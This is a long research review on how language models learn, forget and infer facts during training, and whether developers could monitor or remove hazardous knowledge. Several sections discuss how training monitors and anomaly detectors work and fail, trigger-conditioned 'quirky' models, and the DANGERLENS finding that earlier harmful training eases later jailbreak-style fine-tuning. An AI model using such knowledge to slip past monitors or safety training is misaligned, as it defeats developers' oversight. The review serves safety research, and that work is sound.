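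When the classifier chose among 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7% on average over three models. It rose to 32.0% when the researchers added the correct answer to the list wherever it was missing. A developer testing for a specific fact can always add the correct answer, so the results are encouraging for that use if they hold up.

But the study tested only finished models, so it doesn't show when the hidden facts appeared. A model might have started stating them with more training, or it might have been able to state them earlier and then partly forgotten them. It might also never have stated them, however long training went on. To find out, researchers would have to run the same test on a series of checkpoints.

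### Comparing dictionaries across checkpoints

The probes above require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. Sparse dictionaries could remove this limitation. A sparse dictionary is a large set of patterns, called features, that an algorithm learns from a model's activations. Each list of activations is described as a sum of a few features, and researchers hope that each feature will have a recognisable meaning. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several models, so researchers can check whether a feature exists in all of them or only in some.

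*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used crosscoders to compare Pythia checkpoints taken after about 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. One feature responded to the word ending "-ists", as in "elitists". Its relative effect was 0.45 at the first checkpoint, 0.41 at the second and 0.14 at the last, so the model relied on it mainly early in training. Replacing the original activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction usually increased the loss by less than 0.2. When the checkpoints were far apart, the loss increased by about 0.35 and more features went unused.

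The features they describe in this comparison are about language, not facts, and the study doesn't show that a feature for a fact appears before the model can answer a question about it. Rare facts would be especially hard to find this way. The researchers trained the crosscoders on a sample of the model's training data, and that sample might not mention Varnholt at all. The algorithm would then be unlikely to use one of its features for her hometown. Even if it did, someone would still have to recognise what the feature meant.

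### What it would take to show a lead

For a single fact f, the lead of a probe over a question is

lead(f) = E(f, question) − E(f, probe)

where E is the emergence step under each test. A positive lead means that the probe detected the fact first. None of the studies reported here calculated this for a set of individual facts. Hakimi and colleagues traced the components behind individual facts across checkpoints, but they did not compare when a sign of each fact first appeared inside the model and when it first appeared in the answers.

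A researcher could measure the lead by inserting invented facts at known steps, as Chang and colleagues did, and saving checkpoints often. At each checkpoint, they would fit a probe on some of the facts and test the others with both the probe and questions, recording when each test first passes. Checkpoints need to be frequent because a fact may become detectable at any point between two of them. With tests every 5,000 steps, if the probe first passes at step 60,000 and the question at step 65,000, the true lead could be anything from almost zero to almost 10,000 steps.

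The two tests must also be equally strict. If the probe is more likely to pass by luck than the other test, it will seem to detect facts earlier. This can easily happen if the researcher tries a probe at every layer and counts a pass at any of them. If the layers are independent and each has a 1% chance of a false pass, a 32-layer model has more than a 25% chance of at least one false pass at a single checkpoint. To equalize the tests, the researcher could run both on invented people who appear nowhere in the training text, then adjust the thresholds until each gives the same number of false passes over the whole run.

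The choice of question score matters just as much. A probe can more easily detect a fact before the model's first correct answer than before the answer's log probability rises. Chang and colleagues saw log probabilities rise within 50 steps of an exposure, which leaves very little time for a probe to detect the fact first. A probe might still be useful if it could show whether the model had learned about Varnholt in particular or had only come to expect a Norwegian town.

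The researcher should also report how many facts had a positive lead, not only the average lead. If a probe detects half of the facts 20,000 steps early and the other half 10,000 steps late, the average lead is 5,000 steps, but a developer would get an early warning for at most half of the facts.

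## How does a fact arrive during fine-tuning?

In fine-tuning, a language model usually learns a fact through many repetitions in a short time, and it learns fastest when it has already learned part of the fact in pretraining. Researchers can track this learning more easily than in pretraining because they know which facts the examples contain and can test each one as training proceeds. However, fine-tuning on new facts often makes the model worse at recalling facts it learned earlier.

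### Few texts, many repetitions

In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 chat model with 8 billion parameters on 800 facts from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary for the signs and symptoms of disease. Each fact links a term to its identifier, such as ataxia to HP:0001251. They wrote five prompts for each fact, which gave 4,000 examples, and trained the model for 20 epochs, or passes through the whole set.

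With 32 examples in a batch, an epoch takes 125 training steps, so the model trained on each fact about once every 25 steps, and 100 times in all. In the OLMo experiments of Chang and colleagues, no invented passage appeared more than ten times, and the repeats were 100 steps apart. Each fact also made up about 1/32 of its batch, whereas a sentence in a pretraining batch may make up 1/200,000. A model has much less time to lose what it gained from one exposure when it trains on so little other text before the next.

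### New facts and facts the model already had

A model that starts to answer a question correctly during fine-tuning may have learned the fact from the examples, or it may have had the fact since pretraining and only now learned to give it when asked. To tell these apart, a researcher has to test the model before fine-tuning starts.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues designed such a test in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) and applied it to Google's PaLM 2. They asked the model each question in ten prompts, each with a different set of four solved examples. For every prompt, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 answers sampled from its probabilities, adjusted to favour likely answers. They then sorted the questions into four categories.

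| Category | Ten most likely answers | 160 random answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All correct | Not needed | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some correct | Not needed | 23% |
| Weakly known | None correct | At least one correct | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% |

"Unknown" here means only that the model never gave the answer. A classifier might still have picked it out, as in the *Inside-Out* study.

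Another way to check is to fine-tune the model on other facts and test whether it can state the fact in question. When Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2 only on highly known facts, it correctly answered 98.7% of the highly known test questions, 60.1% of the maybe known, 9.0% of the weakly known and 0.6% of the unknown. Practice at answering questions therefore brought out almost none of the unknown facts. If a model can state one of these facts after being fine-tuned on it, the model most likely learned it during fine-tuning.

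Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi ran a similar check on the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary for describing what genes do. They fine-tuned the model on 400 terms and tested it on 379 others it had got wrong at the start. It gave the right identifier for 22 of these (5.8%) at some point in the 20 epochs. Most of the 22 were among the 40 or so terms for which there was already some sign that the model had learned the identifier. They counted any term the model got right even once, so some of the 22 may be fluctuations.

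### How fast different facts arrive

To find out which facts a model learns quickly, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi borrowed a method from medical statistics. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients survive after a diagnosis, and here it measured how many epochs passed before the model first gave the right identifier. If S(t) is the share of facts still unlearned after epoch t, the share learned is

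F(t) = 1 − S(t)

and the slope of F gives the rate of learning.

They wanted to know whether latent knowledge affects this rate. Before fine-tuning, they sampled 50 answers from the model for each term and counted the model as having latent knowledge of the term if at least one answer was correct. Few terms should pass this test by luck, since a model that picked at random from the ontology's 18,961 identifiers would pass for about two of the 800 terms. But the test misses weak associations. A model that gives the right identifier a probability of 1% will fail to produce it in 50 attempts about 60% of the time.

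The model knew 2.8% of the identifiers before training and had learned 71.9% by the end. These are the results for terms with and without latent knowledge:

| | With latent knowledge | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first correct answer | 2.9 epochs | 11.4 epochs |
| Highest rate of learning | 21.1% of terms per epoch, at epoch 2 | 9.7% per epoch, at epoch 4 |
| Learned by epoch 20 | 98.4% | 69.7% |

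The model also learned terms faster when it had more latent knowledge of them. When at least a tenth of the random answers were correct, it learned the term after 1.0 epoch on average, compared with 3.4 epochs for the other terms it had latent knowledge of. This would be expected if each exposure adds to the log probability of the right answer, since an answer that starts out more probable needs fewer exposures to become the most probable one.

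The researchers also estimated hazard ratios, which compare how fast the model learns two groups of facts that it hasn't learned yet. The ratio for latent knowledge was 2.72. Averaged over the run, the model learned terms it had latent knowledge of at 2.72 times the rate of otherwise similar terms, though this advantage changed from epoch to epoch. How often an identifier appeared in medical articles had a smaller effect (1.44), and how often the term itself appeared had no detectable effect.

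Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi call latent knowledge the strongest predictor, but this depends on how the predictors are compared. The number of diseases that experts have linked to a term had a hazard ratio of 2.42 per standard deviation, so a term two standard deviations above average would have a ratio of almost six. That is more than twice the ratio for latent knowledge, which a term either has or lacks.

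A model also doesn't need latent knowledge of a fact to learn it. The percentages in the table imply that the model had latent knowledge of only about 60 of the 800 terms, so it had shown no earlier sign of knowing roughly nine in ten of the terms it learned. A developer could use the test to predict which facts a model will learn first, but not to conclude that it won't learn the others.

Identifiers are also unusual facts, because a string of seven digits has little meaning that could help a model remember it. The researchers tried only one model and one learning rate, and they used LoRA, a common method that saves memory by training a small set of added parameters instead of the model's own. The number of epochs needed to learn a fact would probably differ with other settings.

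### Why a falling loss can mislead

Developers often judge fine-tuning by the loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting the text. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* tested how reliable the loss is when a model trains on the same documents for a very long time. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 chat model for 100 epochs on up-to-date Wikipedia pages about 100 people and places. After each epoch, they asked the model ten questions about each page and scored each reply by the share of the correct answer's words it contained.

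The loss fell quickly and then levelled off. The recall score peaked at 37% to 38% between epochs 3 and 5, then fell to between 20% and 23% and stayed there. In other results in the paper, the same model scored about 30% before this training, so by the end it was answering questions about these pages worse than before it trained on them.

The loss may not reflect such a collapse because it averages over every token, and few tokens state the facts in question. Suppose a page has 1,000 tokens, and 20 of them state new facts. If the negative log probability rises by 1 for each of those 20 and falls by 0.05 for each of the other 980, the average still falls by about 0.03, even though the model has become much worse on the new facts.

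Even a low loss on those 20 tokens wouldn't show that the model can answer questions, because it may have tied each fact to the surrounding words instead of the name, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

The researchers conclude that later training overwrote the facts. They traced which connections inside the model contributed to its answers about heads of state, and found that many had changed by the end of the first epoch. But the model may have lost much of its ability to answer questions, in which case it could fail a question about a fact it still has. They trained a chat model on plain text, without the markers that separate a user's question from the reply. Within ten epochs, its accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions fell from 50% to below 30%. Guessing would give 25% or 33%, depending on the number of options.

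Measuring the log probability of each correct answer, or giving the final model a few solved examples, would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, a developer who chose the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have ended up with one of the worst at answering questions.

### What happens to the old facts

Gekhman and colleagues asked in 2024 whether learning new facts makes a model more likely to hallucinate, which here means giving wrong answers to questions it could answer before. They fine-tuned PaLM 2 on sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on the test questions fell. A simple formula fitted the results well (R² = 0.86):

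accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of all training examples that are known facts the model answers correctly, and u is the same share for unknown facts. Suppose half of the examples are known and half unknown. When the model has learned all the known facts but only a tenth of the unknown ones, k is 0.5 and u is 0.05, and the formula gives an accuracy of 40.1%. Once it has learned everything, u is 0.5 and the accuracy is 36.4%.

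Stopping early avoided most of the damage. When the training set contained only unknown facts, the model correctly answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions at its best checkpoint, after five to ten epochs, but only 55.8% after 50 epochs.

Zucchet and colleagues found much faster forgetting in their small models trained on invented biographies. They pretrained a model on 64,000 people and then fine-tuned it on new ones. Its performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. The model still answered some questions about the original people correctly, even when its average loss was close to that of a model with no knowledge of individuals.

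Mixing some of the original biographies into the fine-tuning text, a technique called replay, reduced the final damage and helped the model recover, but it didn't prevent the initial drop.

Part of the explanation may be that the model already gave confident wrong answers about people it had never trained on. Fine-tuning has to correct these answers before it can teach the right ones, and the large corrections may disturb what the model has stored about other people. The attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, so the damage was probably in the feed-forward layers. Zucchet and colleagues got similar results from a tiny network with one feed-forward layer and no attention, which supports that conclusion.

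Fine-tuning a model on people who had appeared only rarely in pretraining did not cause this drop. Accuracy on these people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. As with the ontology terms, training works better on facts the model has already partly learned, and here it also did less harm.

A model with 44 million parameters that has trained only on biographies may be unusually fragile. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) studied larger models trained on ordinary text. They fine-tuned a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it knew. Its accuracy on those other facts peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, while it was learning the question format. Accuracy then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts, and stopped falling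 once it had learned them. Accuracy didn't fall when the training set contained only known facts.

Here the model's score on the old facts fell as it learned the new ones, not before. But learning the format raised that score at the start, which could have hidden an early loss of old facts.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested where the damage occurs by training only some of the parameters:

| Parameters trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
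|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Training the attention layers was enough for the model to learn how to answer questions, but it needed the feed-forward layers to learn new facts, and the damage to old facts came from training those layers. This agrees with what Zucchet and colleagues found in much smaller models.

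Forgetting seems to depend more on how closely the new names resemble real ones than on the number of new facts. When the new facts were about invented places with realistic names, such as a city called Bergadena in Greece, the model began to make mistakes about real cities. When the names were random strings of letters and digits, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. If a lack of capacity caused the forgetting, the random names should have done as much harm.

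A model can also learn new facts while forgetting few old ones. Kaplan and colleagues used a method called self-distillation. They first trained a copy of the model on known facts for one epoch, then trained the model on all the data, penalizing it when its probabilities differed from the copy's. Accuracy on the other known facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts as it did without the penalty.

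Fine-tuning on unknown facts also leads to more errors in long answers and in ordinary instruction data, according to the studies that *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reviews. The damage is uneven. Of 43 Gene Ontology terms that Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's model got right before fine-tuning, it got 24 wrong at least once during training. Terms in the training set were far less likely to be lost than terms outside it (hazard ratio 0.10). One wrong answer counted as a loss even if the model later recovered, so probably fewer than 24 terms were lost for good.

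### When a new fact turns up in the wrong place

A newly taught fact can also affect answers about unrelated topics. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, call this "priming". One of their invented texts states that people associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model completed a sentence about the colour of polluted water by saying it is often a muddy brown but "can also be vermilion".

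They wrote 1,320 such texts around 12 keywords, which were colours, places, jobs and foods. They trained PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models on one text at a time by adding it to 20 to 40 batches of other training text. To measure the spread, they gave the model unrelated sentences on the same theme and calculated

priming score = average of (probability of the keyword after training / probability before)

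If the probability of "vermilion" as the colour of sand rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, that sentence contributes a value of 100. A high score doesn't always mean that the model's answers change, since "vermilion" would still be very unlikely.

The best predictor of the priming score was how surprising the keyword was in its text before training. The word usually spread if the model had given it a probability below about 1 in 1,000, and hardly spread otherwise. This pattern appeared after only three exposures spaced 20 steps apart. Sun and colleagues then rewrote the texts that had spread most, adding intermediate statements that made the keyword less surprising. This reduced the median score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in the other two models, which is good evidence that surprise is a cause of the spread, though they could not explain the mechanism.

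In PaLM 2, discarding the largest 8% of the parameter changes and keeping the rest cut the median score by 96%, and the model still learned the text.

Priming can make a researcher think a model has learned a fact when it hasn't. Suppose training on the sentence about Ilse Varnholt makes Tromsø more likely as anyone's hometown, raising its probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. Tromsø's log probability as Varnholt's hometown then rises by 3.0, although the model has learned nothing specific to her. The invented people used as controls would show the same rise.

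### Learning again after earlier exposure

Two models can give the same answers and still respond differently to further training, because one has trained on similar material before. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this with harmful requests in *DANGERLENS*. They made two versions of each of three Qwen1.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. One version received only safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The other trained on 1,000 examples of harmful compliance before receiving the same safety training. Afterwards, both versions complied with fewer than 1% of the harmful requests in a standard test.

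The researchers then trained both versions on the same small set of harmful examples. After 200 examples, the 4-billion-parameter model with earlier exposure complied with 44.8% of the requests, and the one without complied with 32.9%. The gap was smaller for the other sizes, at about 7 percentage points for the smallest model and 4 for the largest, where single runs varied by more than the gap. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the gap disappeared after 800 examples.

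Earlier exposure therefore gave the models a head start, but most of the change came from the new examples, which made even the models without earlier exposure much more compliant. The models' activations also differed slightly before this last stage. When Yang and colleagues translated activations from the middle and later layers into lists of 20 likely words, the models with earlier exposure had more words for harmful goals and methods, with an average of about one extra word in every ten lists.

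The experiment measured whether a model complies, not whether it can recall a particular fact, and a model may become more willing to answer without knowing more than before. To test a single fact, a researcher could teach a model where Varnholt grew up, train it on other text until it no longer gives the answer, and then count how many exposures it needs to relearn the fact. The researcher would compare that count with the count for a second model that had never trained on her name. The results for ontology terms and for rarely mentioned people suggest that the first model would need fewer exposures, even if neither model gave the answer when tested beforehand.

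## Could a monitor notice a hazardous fact while it is being learned?

A developer could probably notice a language model learning a hazardous fact if they had listed that fact in advance and the model learned it slowly, over many exposures. They would be much less likely to notice a fact that was not on the list, that the model learned within a few hundred steps, or that it worked out from harmless texts. No one seems to have published a trial of this kind of monitoring on a full pretraining run, so most of the evidence comes from related experiments.

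### What a training monitor would need

A training monitor tests checkpoints during training and raises an alarm or halts the run when the model passes a test. Such a monitor could be called a "circuit breaker", but AI researchers already use that term for a method that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024. Circuit breakers change a model's activations on harmful requests so that they no longer resemble the original ones, while keeping its behaviour on other requests the same (Easley and Farquhar, *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, 2025). They are meant to stop harmful output, whereas a training monitor is meant to detect what a model has learned.

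The developer first needs a list of hazardous facts to test for. Ilse Varnholt's hometown, Tromsø, can stand in for one here. The monitor needs a test that detects the fact in any form, since a model may complete a sentence about her hometown long before it can answer a true-or-false question about it. The monitor also needs a threshold for raising the alarm, and it must test often enough to leave time to act.

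The monitor needs little computation. If the list has 1,000 facts, each with 40 prompts of 100 tokens, testing 100 checkpoints takes 400 million tokens. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and measured the computation involved. By their figures, these tests would add about 0.02% to the computation for such a run.

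Each of their training runs took about five days to complete 131,000 steps, or roughly 3.4 seconds per step. A monitor that tested the model every 1,000 steps would therefore produce results about once an hour.

Outside researchers usually have to work with checkpoints that are further apart. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 has a public checkpoint about every 4 billion tokens, but Apertus, a model of similar size, has one only about every 210 billion. Based on Chang and colleagues' extrapolation, a model could lose nearly everything it gained from a series of exposures within 210 billion tokens. Developers can save checkpoints more often than they publish them, so this is mainly a problem for outside auditors.

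### How much warning could it give?

The best argument for a monitor is that a fact's probability usually rises before the model's answer changes. In the earlier example of gradual learning, each exposure added 0.5 to the log probability of Tromsø, and Tromsø became the most likely answer at the tenth exposure. A monitor that raised an alarm after a rise of 2.0 would do so at the fourth exposure. If the exposures were 5,000 steps apart, the alarm would come 30,000 steps before the model began to answer Tromsø, or about 28 hours at the speed of O'Brien and colleagues' run.

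Even a rise that doesn't occur for the invented people used as controls gives little warning if the exposures are close together. If they were 50 steps apart, the same alarm would come only 300 steps, or about 17 minutes, before the answer changed. A monitor that tested every 1,000 steps could miss the whole process.

Exposures to technical facts may well come close together near the end of training. O'Brien and colleagues first trained their models on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a much larger share of specialised material, including 11 billion tokens of scientific papers. This last stage had about 12,000 steps and would have taken about 11 hours. Fine-tuning can be even faster, and the monitor would then have to test every few dozen steps.

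Tests in the middle of a run may also underestimate what the model has learned. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models whose full training runs were 20 billion or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same token counts in a run of 160 billion. The checkpoints did consistently worse on both general test questions and mathematics, probably because they were taken before the learning rate falls towards the end of a run. A fact could therefore stay below the threshold for most of a run and then cross it as the learning rate falls, even without many new exposures.

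To allow for this underestimate, a developer could copy a checkpoint, train the copy briefly with a falling learning rate, and test the copy. This would take far more compute than asking the questions alone. The *EvoLM* results are averages over many questions, so they don't show how far a test would underestimate the model's knowledge of any single fact.

### The list is itself dangerous

Anyone who stole a list of hazardous facts, with correct answers and several wordings of each, could use it as a handbook. If the list leaked into the training data, it could also teach the model the facts the monitor is meant to detect.

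Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, faced this problem when they wrote a public test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They asked experts to flag sensitive questions, had two more experts check each biology and chemistry question, and took legal advice on export controls. They removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. The first version of the benchmark had 4,157 questions and cost over $200,000 to develop.

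They solved this by testing knowledge close to the dangerous information, such as an earlier step towards it or one component of it. A monitor could do the same, which would make its list safer to store, but its alarms would mean only that the model had learned something nearby. It could also miss the hazardous fact, because a model could learn that fact from a single document without learning the nearby facts on the list.

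### Most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate test produces many false alarms when a monitor runs it thousands of times. Suppose the monitor tests 1,000 facts at each of 100 checkpoints, and each test has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. That makes 100,000 tests and about 100 false alarms.

Now suppose the model learns five of the facts and the monitor has a 90% chance of catching each one. It will raise 4.5 true alarms on average, so only about 4% of all alarms will be true. In a run of 47 days, which is how long the larger Olmo 3 trained before fine-tuning, the developer would get about two false alarms a day and a true one about every ten days. The developer would not halt an expensive run for every alarm, and staff who investigated each one might soon stop taking them seriously.

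The developer could require the fact to pass again at the next checkpoint. If the errors are independent, the chance of two false passes in a row is one in a million, and almost all false alarms disappear. But a false pass may well repeat, and the last row of this table assumes that half of them do.

| Rule | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 100 | 4.5 | 4% |
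| Two passes in a row, independent errors | 0.1 | 4 | 98% |
| Two passes in a row, half of false passes repeat | 50 | 4 | 7% |

The second test also delays the alarm by one checkpoint, or about 11 hours if 100 checkpoints are spread over 47 days. A fact that first passes at the last checkpoint gets no second test.

The developer also has to establish that the false-alarm rate is as low as 0.1%. Invented facts can serve as controls, but the developer would need about 3,000 independent tests without a false alarm to be 95% confident of this.

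A monitor could also raise the alarm only when many facts pass at once. With 1,000 facts on the list, about one will pass by luck at each checkpoint. If the errors are independent, the chance that six or more pass by luck at the same checkpoint at any point in the run is about 6%. This rule would suit a developer who wants to know when a model becomes knowledgeable about a whole subject, but it would usually miss a single decisive fact.

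### Looking for anomalies without a list

If a monitor could recognise hazardous learning from the model's activations alone, the developer wouldn't need a list of hazardous facts. The nearest existing technique is mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for cases where a model's activations differ from those on examples the developer trusts.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and Mistral models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others. They trained anomaly detectors on easy questions with names from the first group, then tested whether the detectors could identify when a model was following the faulty rule on harder questions with new names.

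One detector measured how far the activations were from their average on the trusted examples, relative to how much they normally vary. For a single activation, this is

distance = |x − μ| / σ

Here x is the new value, μ is the average on trusted examples and σ is the standard deviation. If an activation averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 4.0 has a distance of 4. The full method combines all the activations in a layer and accounts for correlations between them.

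Johnston and colleagues scored each detector by how often it would rank a random anomalous example above a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best detector that could also use unlabelled examples from the test set averaged 0.94 for Mistral but 0.79 for Llama. On questions other than arithmetic, average scores for Llama were all below 0.8, and many were close to 0.5. They conclude that "no detector is effective across all models and tasks".

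The detectors' earlier success may have come partly from recognising names. In the original version of the task, every normal prompt used the name Alice and every faulty one used Bob, and detection usually became harder when the researchers added more names. Combining several types of detector might not help much, because tasks that were hard for one type were usually hard for the others.

Detecting a hazardous fact while a model is learning it would be even harder. Johnston and colleagues compared different inputs to one finished model, whereas a training monitor would have to compare checkpoints whose parameters have all changed. Every training step also teaches the model many harmless things, so novelty alone is a poor sign of danger.

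Suppose a model learns a billion facts during training and 1,000 of them are hazardous. A detector that catches 90% of the hazardous facts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise 900 true alarms and about ten million false ones.

No known feature of a model's activations marks a fact as hazardous. Whether a metal's melting point is dangerous to know depends on what someone could do with it, and the model may store it the same way as any other melting point. A developer could train a classifier to recognise dangerous subjects, but would then need a list of subjects instead of a list of facts. The classifier could also run on the training text before the model is trained on it, which is how data filtering works.

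### What WMDP measures

A developer might build a monitor on WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), the usual public test for hazardous knowledge. Its four-option questions cover only specialist knowledge that could lead towards a weapon. Li and colleagues distinguish this from general knowledge, such as what mitochondria do, and from the hazardous information itself.

Li and colleagues say that some of the benchmark's biology consists mainly of things that a person with little skill could easily find online. There seems to be no reliable figure for how much of the benchmark is harmless. *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) modifies WMDP into a test of complex harmful tasks that require both specialist knowledge and reasoning.

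To check the benchmark, Li and colleagues tested two models on the 122 questions they had withheld. Each model scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after further training designed to remove such knowledge. This is some evidence that the public questions predict knowledge of more sensitive material. But both sets of questions came from the same project and are multiple choice, and only two models were tested. The check also doesn't show that a model with a high score can help someone build a weapon.

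The multiple-choice format also inflates the scores. O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest answer was right for 46% of the biology questions. They also gave three language models the answer options without the questions, and all three models picked the right answer 405 times out of 1,273. These are the results for their own model, trained on unfiltered data:

| Biology questions | Number | Accuracy | Accuracy corrected for chance |
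|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,273 | 52.8% | 37% |
| Those that three models answered from the options alone | 405 | 73.3% | 64% |
| The rest | 868 | 43.2% | 24% |

Removing the easily guessed questions cuts the model's apparent knowledge by about a third. This filter may be too strict, because a model that knows biology well may recognize the true option without seeing the question.

A model trained on heavily filtered data scored 35% on the 868 multiple-choice questions, but 24%, which is about chance, on a test that compared the probabilities of the answers without listing them as options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for multiple choice. If so, a monitor that used multiple choice could raise an alarm about a model that had learned very little biology.

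A model might score low only because it isn't used to the format. O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions about other subjects, and its score on the 868 questions rose only from 33.9% to 35.8%. That largely rules out this explanation for their finished model, but an early checkpoint might have much more trouble with the format.

Nobody seems to have published WMDP scores across the checkpoints of a pretraining run. O'Brien and colleagues report only that they trained their models until the unfiltered version passed 50% on the biology questions. They have released intermediate checkpoints for most of their models, including some from just before the final training stage, which includes scientific papers, so another researcher could plot the scores and see how much of the rise comes in that stage.

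It's also hard to choose a score at which to halt a run. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives biology scores of 78% to 86% for four openly available models and chemistry scores of 65% to 77%. A threshold of 50% on the biology questions would have stopped all four, as well as O'Brien and colleagues' five-day run, while a threshold of 90% would have stopped none of them.

### Facts that no text states

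A model can sometimes infer a fact that appears in none of its training texts. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and five places with names like "City 50337". One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km.

That distance alone fits any point on a large circle around Sydney. A second distance from another city usually leaves two possible points, and a third leaves one. Here that point is Paris, although this isn't stated in any training example. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so no single example revealed the location, and added small errors to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised.

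After training on about 5,000 examples per place, the model could often identify the city and its country and say what people ate there, without writing out any reasoning. It consistently did better than a baseline that measured how often it gave the same answers to questions about other places. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on this and three other tasks. On a task with mathematical functions, GPT-3.5 learned some functions but not others.

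A model might piece together a hazardous fact in the same way, even if a developer had removed every text that stated it. Unlike a text filter, a monitor tests the model itself, so it could still detect the fact if it was on the list. But a search of the training batches would find no text that stated the fact, so the developer wouldn't know when to expect the model to learn it or which texts the model had learned it from.

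The model's task in the experiment was much easier than piecing together a real hazardous fact would be. The model trained on thousands of similar examples about each place and had already learned where Paris was, so it only had to connect a new name with a familiar city. Evidence for a rare technical fact would probably be sparse, varied and mixed with errors, and the answer might be new to the model.

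*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found a related ability in GPT-4o. After training on descriptions of invented chatbots, the model could infer which chatbot had produced a set of sample replies. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability. Berglund and colleagues described a simpler case in 2023, according to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). A model fine-tuned on the statement that a chatbot called Pangolin speaks German replied in German when prompted as Pangolin. The stronger model did better in both comparisons between models, so more recent models may be better at this than those tested.

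A model may also combine facts only when it answers a question, and only if it can write out the intermediate step, as with the models that Balesni and colleagues tested. A monitor that tested only immediate answers would then miss the combined fact, even though a user could get it by letting the model reason first. Letting the model reason during tests would help, but early checkpoints may not reason well enough for this to work.

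### From knowing a fact to giving practical help

Even a true alarm would not show that the model had become dangerous. Li and colleagues note that a model with a high WMDP score may lack the reasoning to combine its knowledge in the right order. O'Brien and colleagues add that giving real help with a biological weapon may require other abilities, such as interpreting images or using software tools.

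Practical ability may also improve at a different time from factual knowledge. *How2Everything* (2026) tested models on harmless how-to instructions from the web. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 10.4 at the end of its main pretraining stage, which had taken more than 900,000 steps. It scored 22.3 after a much shorter stage on selected data and 27.4 after fine-tuning. The model may have learned many new facts in those later stages, or it may only have become better at writing instructions from what it already knew. In the second case, a monitor that tested single facts would miss the improvement.

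A model can also use a fact it hasn't learned if the fact is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave models a passage containing the answer to each one. Models trained on filtered data did well on this test, though they knew much less about the subject without a passage. If a user can find hazardous information elsewhere and put it in the prompt, stopping the model from learning it removes only part of the risk. However, the model may add less for a user who already has the information.

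A controlled trial would measure practical help more directly. Some people would attempt a harmless task similar to the hazardous one with a model, and others would attempt it without one. The trial would measure everything the model contributes, including explanations and troubleshooting. But even a large effect wouldn't show how much of the help came from any one fact, which a developer would need to know to decide whether learning that fact justifies halting a run.

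## What can a developer do to stop or undo the learning?

Developers have the best chance of keeping a hazardous fact out of a language model if they remove the text that states it before training starts. During training, they can return to an earlier checkpoint, but this helps only if the model learned the fact recently and from a few passages. Training a finished model to forget the fact mostly hides it rather than removing it. Nearly all the evidence is about whole subjects, such as biology or medicine, so it is only indirect evidence about single facts.

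### Filtering the text before training

O'Brien and colleagues designed their filter to handle hundreds of billions of tokens. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents related to dangerous biology, and a simple text search then flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. The search cleared about 92% of the documents, and a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, could then check the rest. The whole process took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

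They trained one model without any of the flagged documents, which made up about 8% of the main training text and 9% of the text for the final stage. For another model, they used the classifier to return harmless documents to the final stage, so that stage lost only 5% of its text. Neither model did noticeably worse on subjects other than biology.

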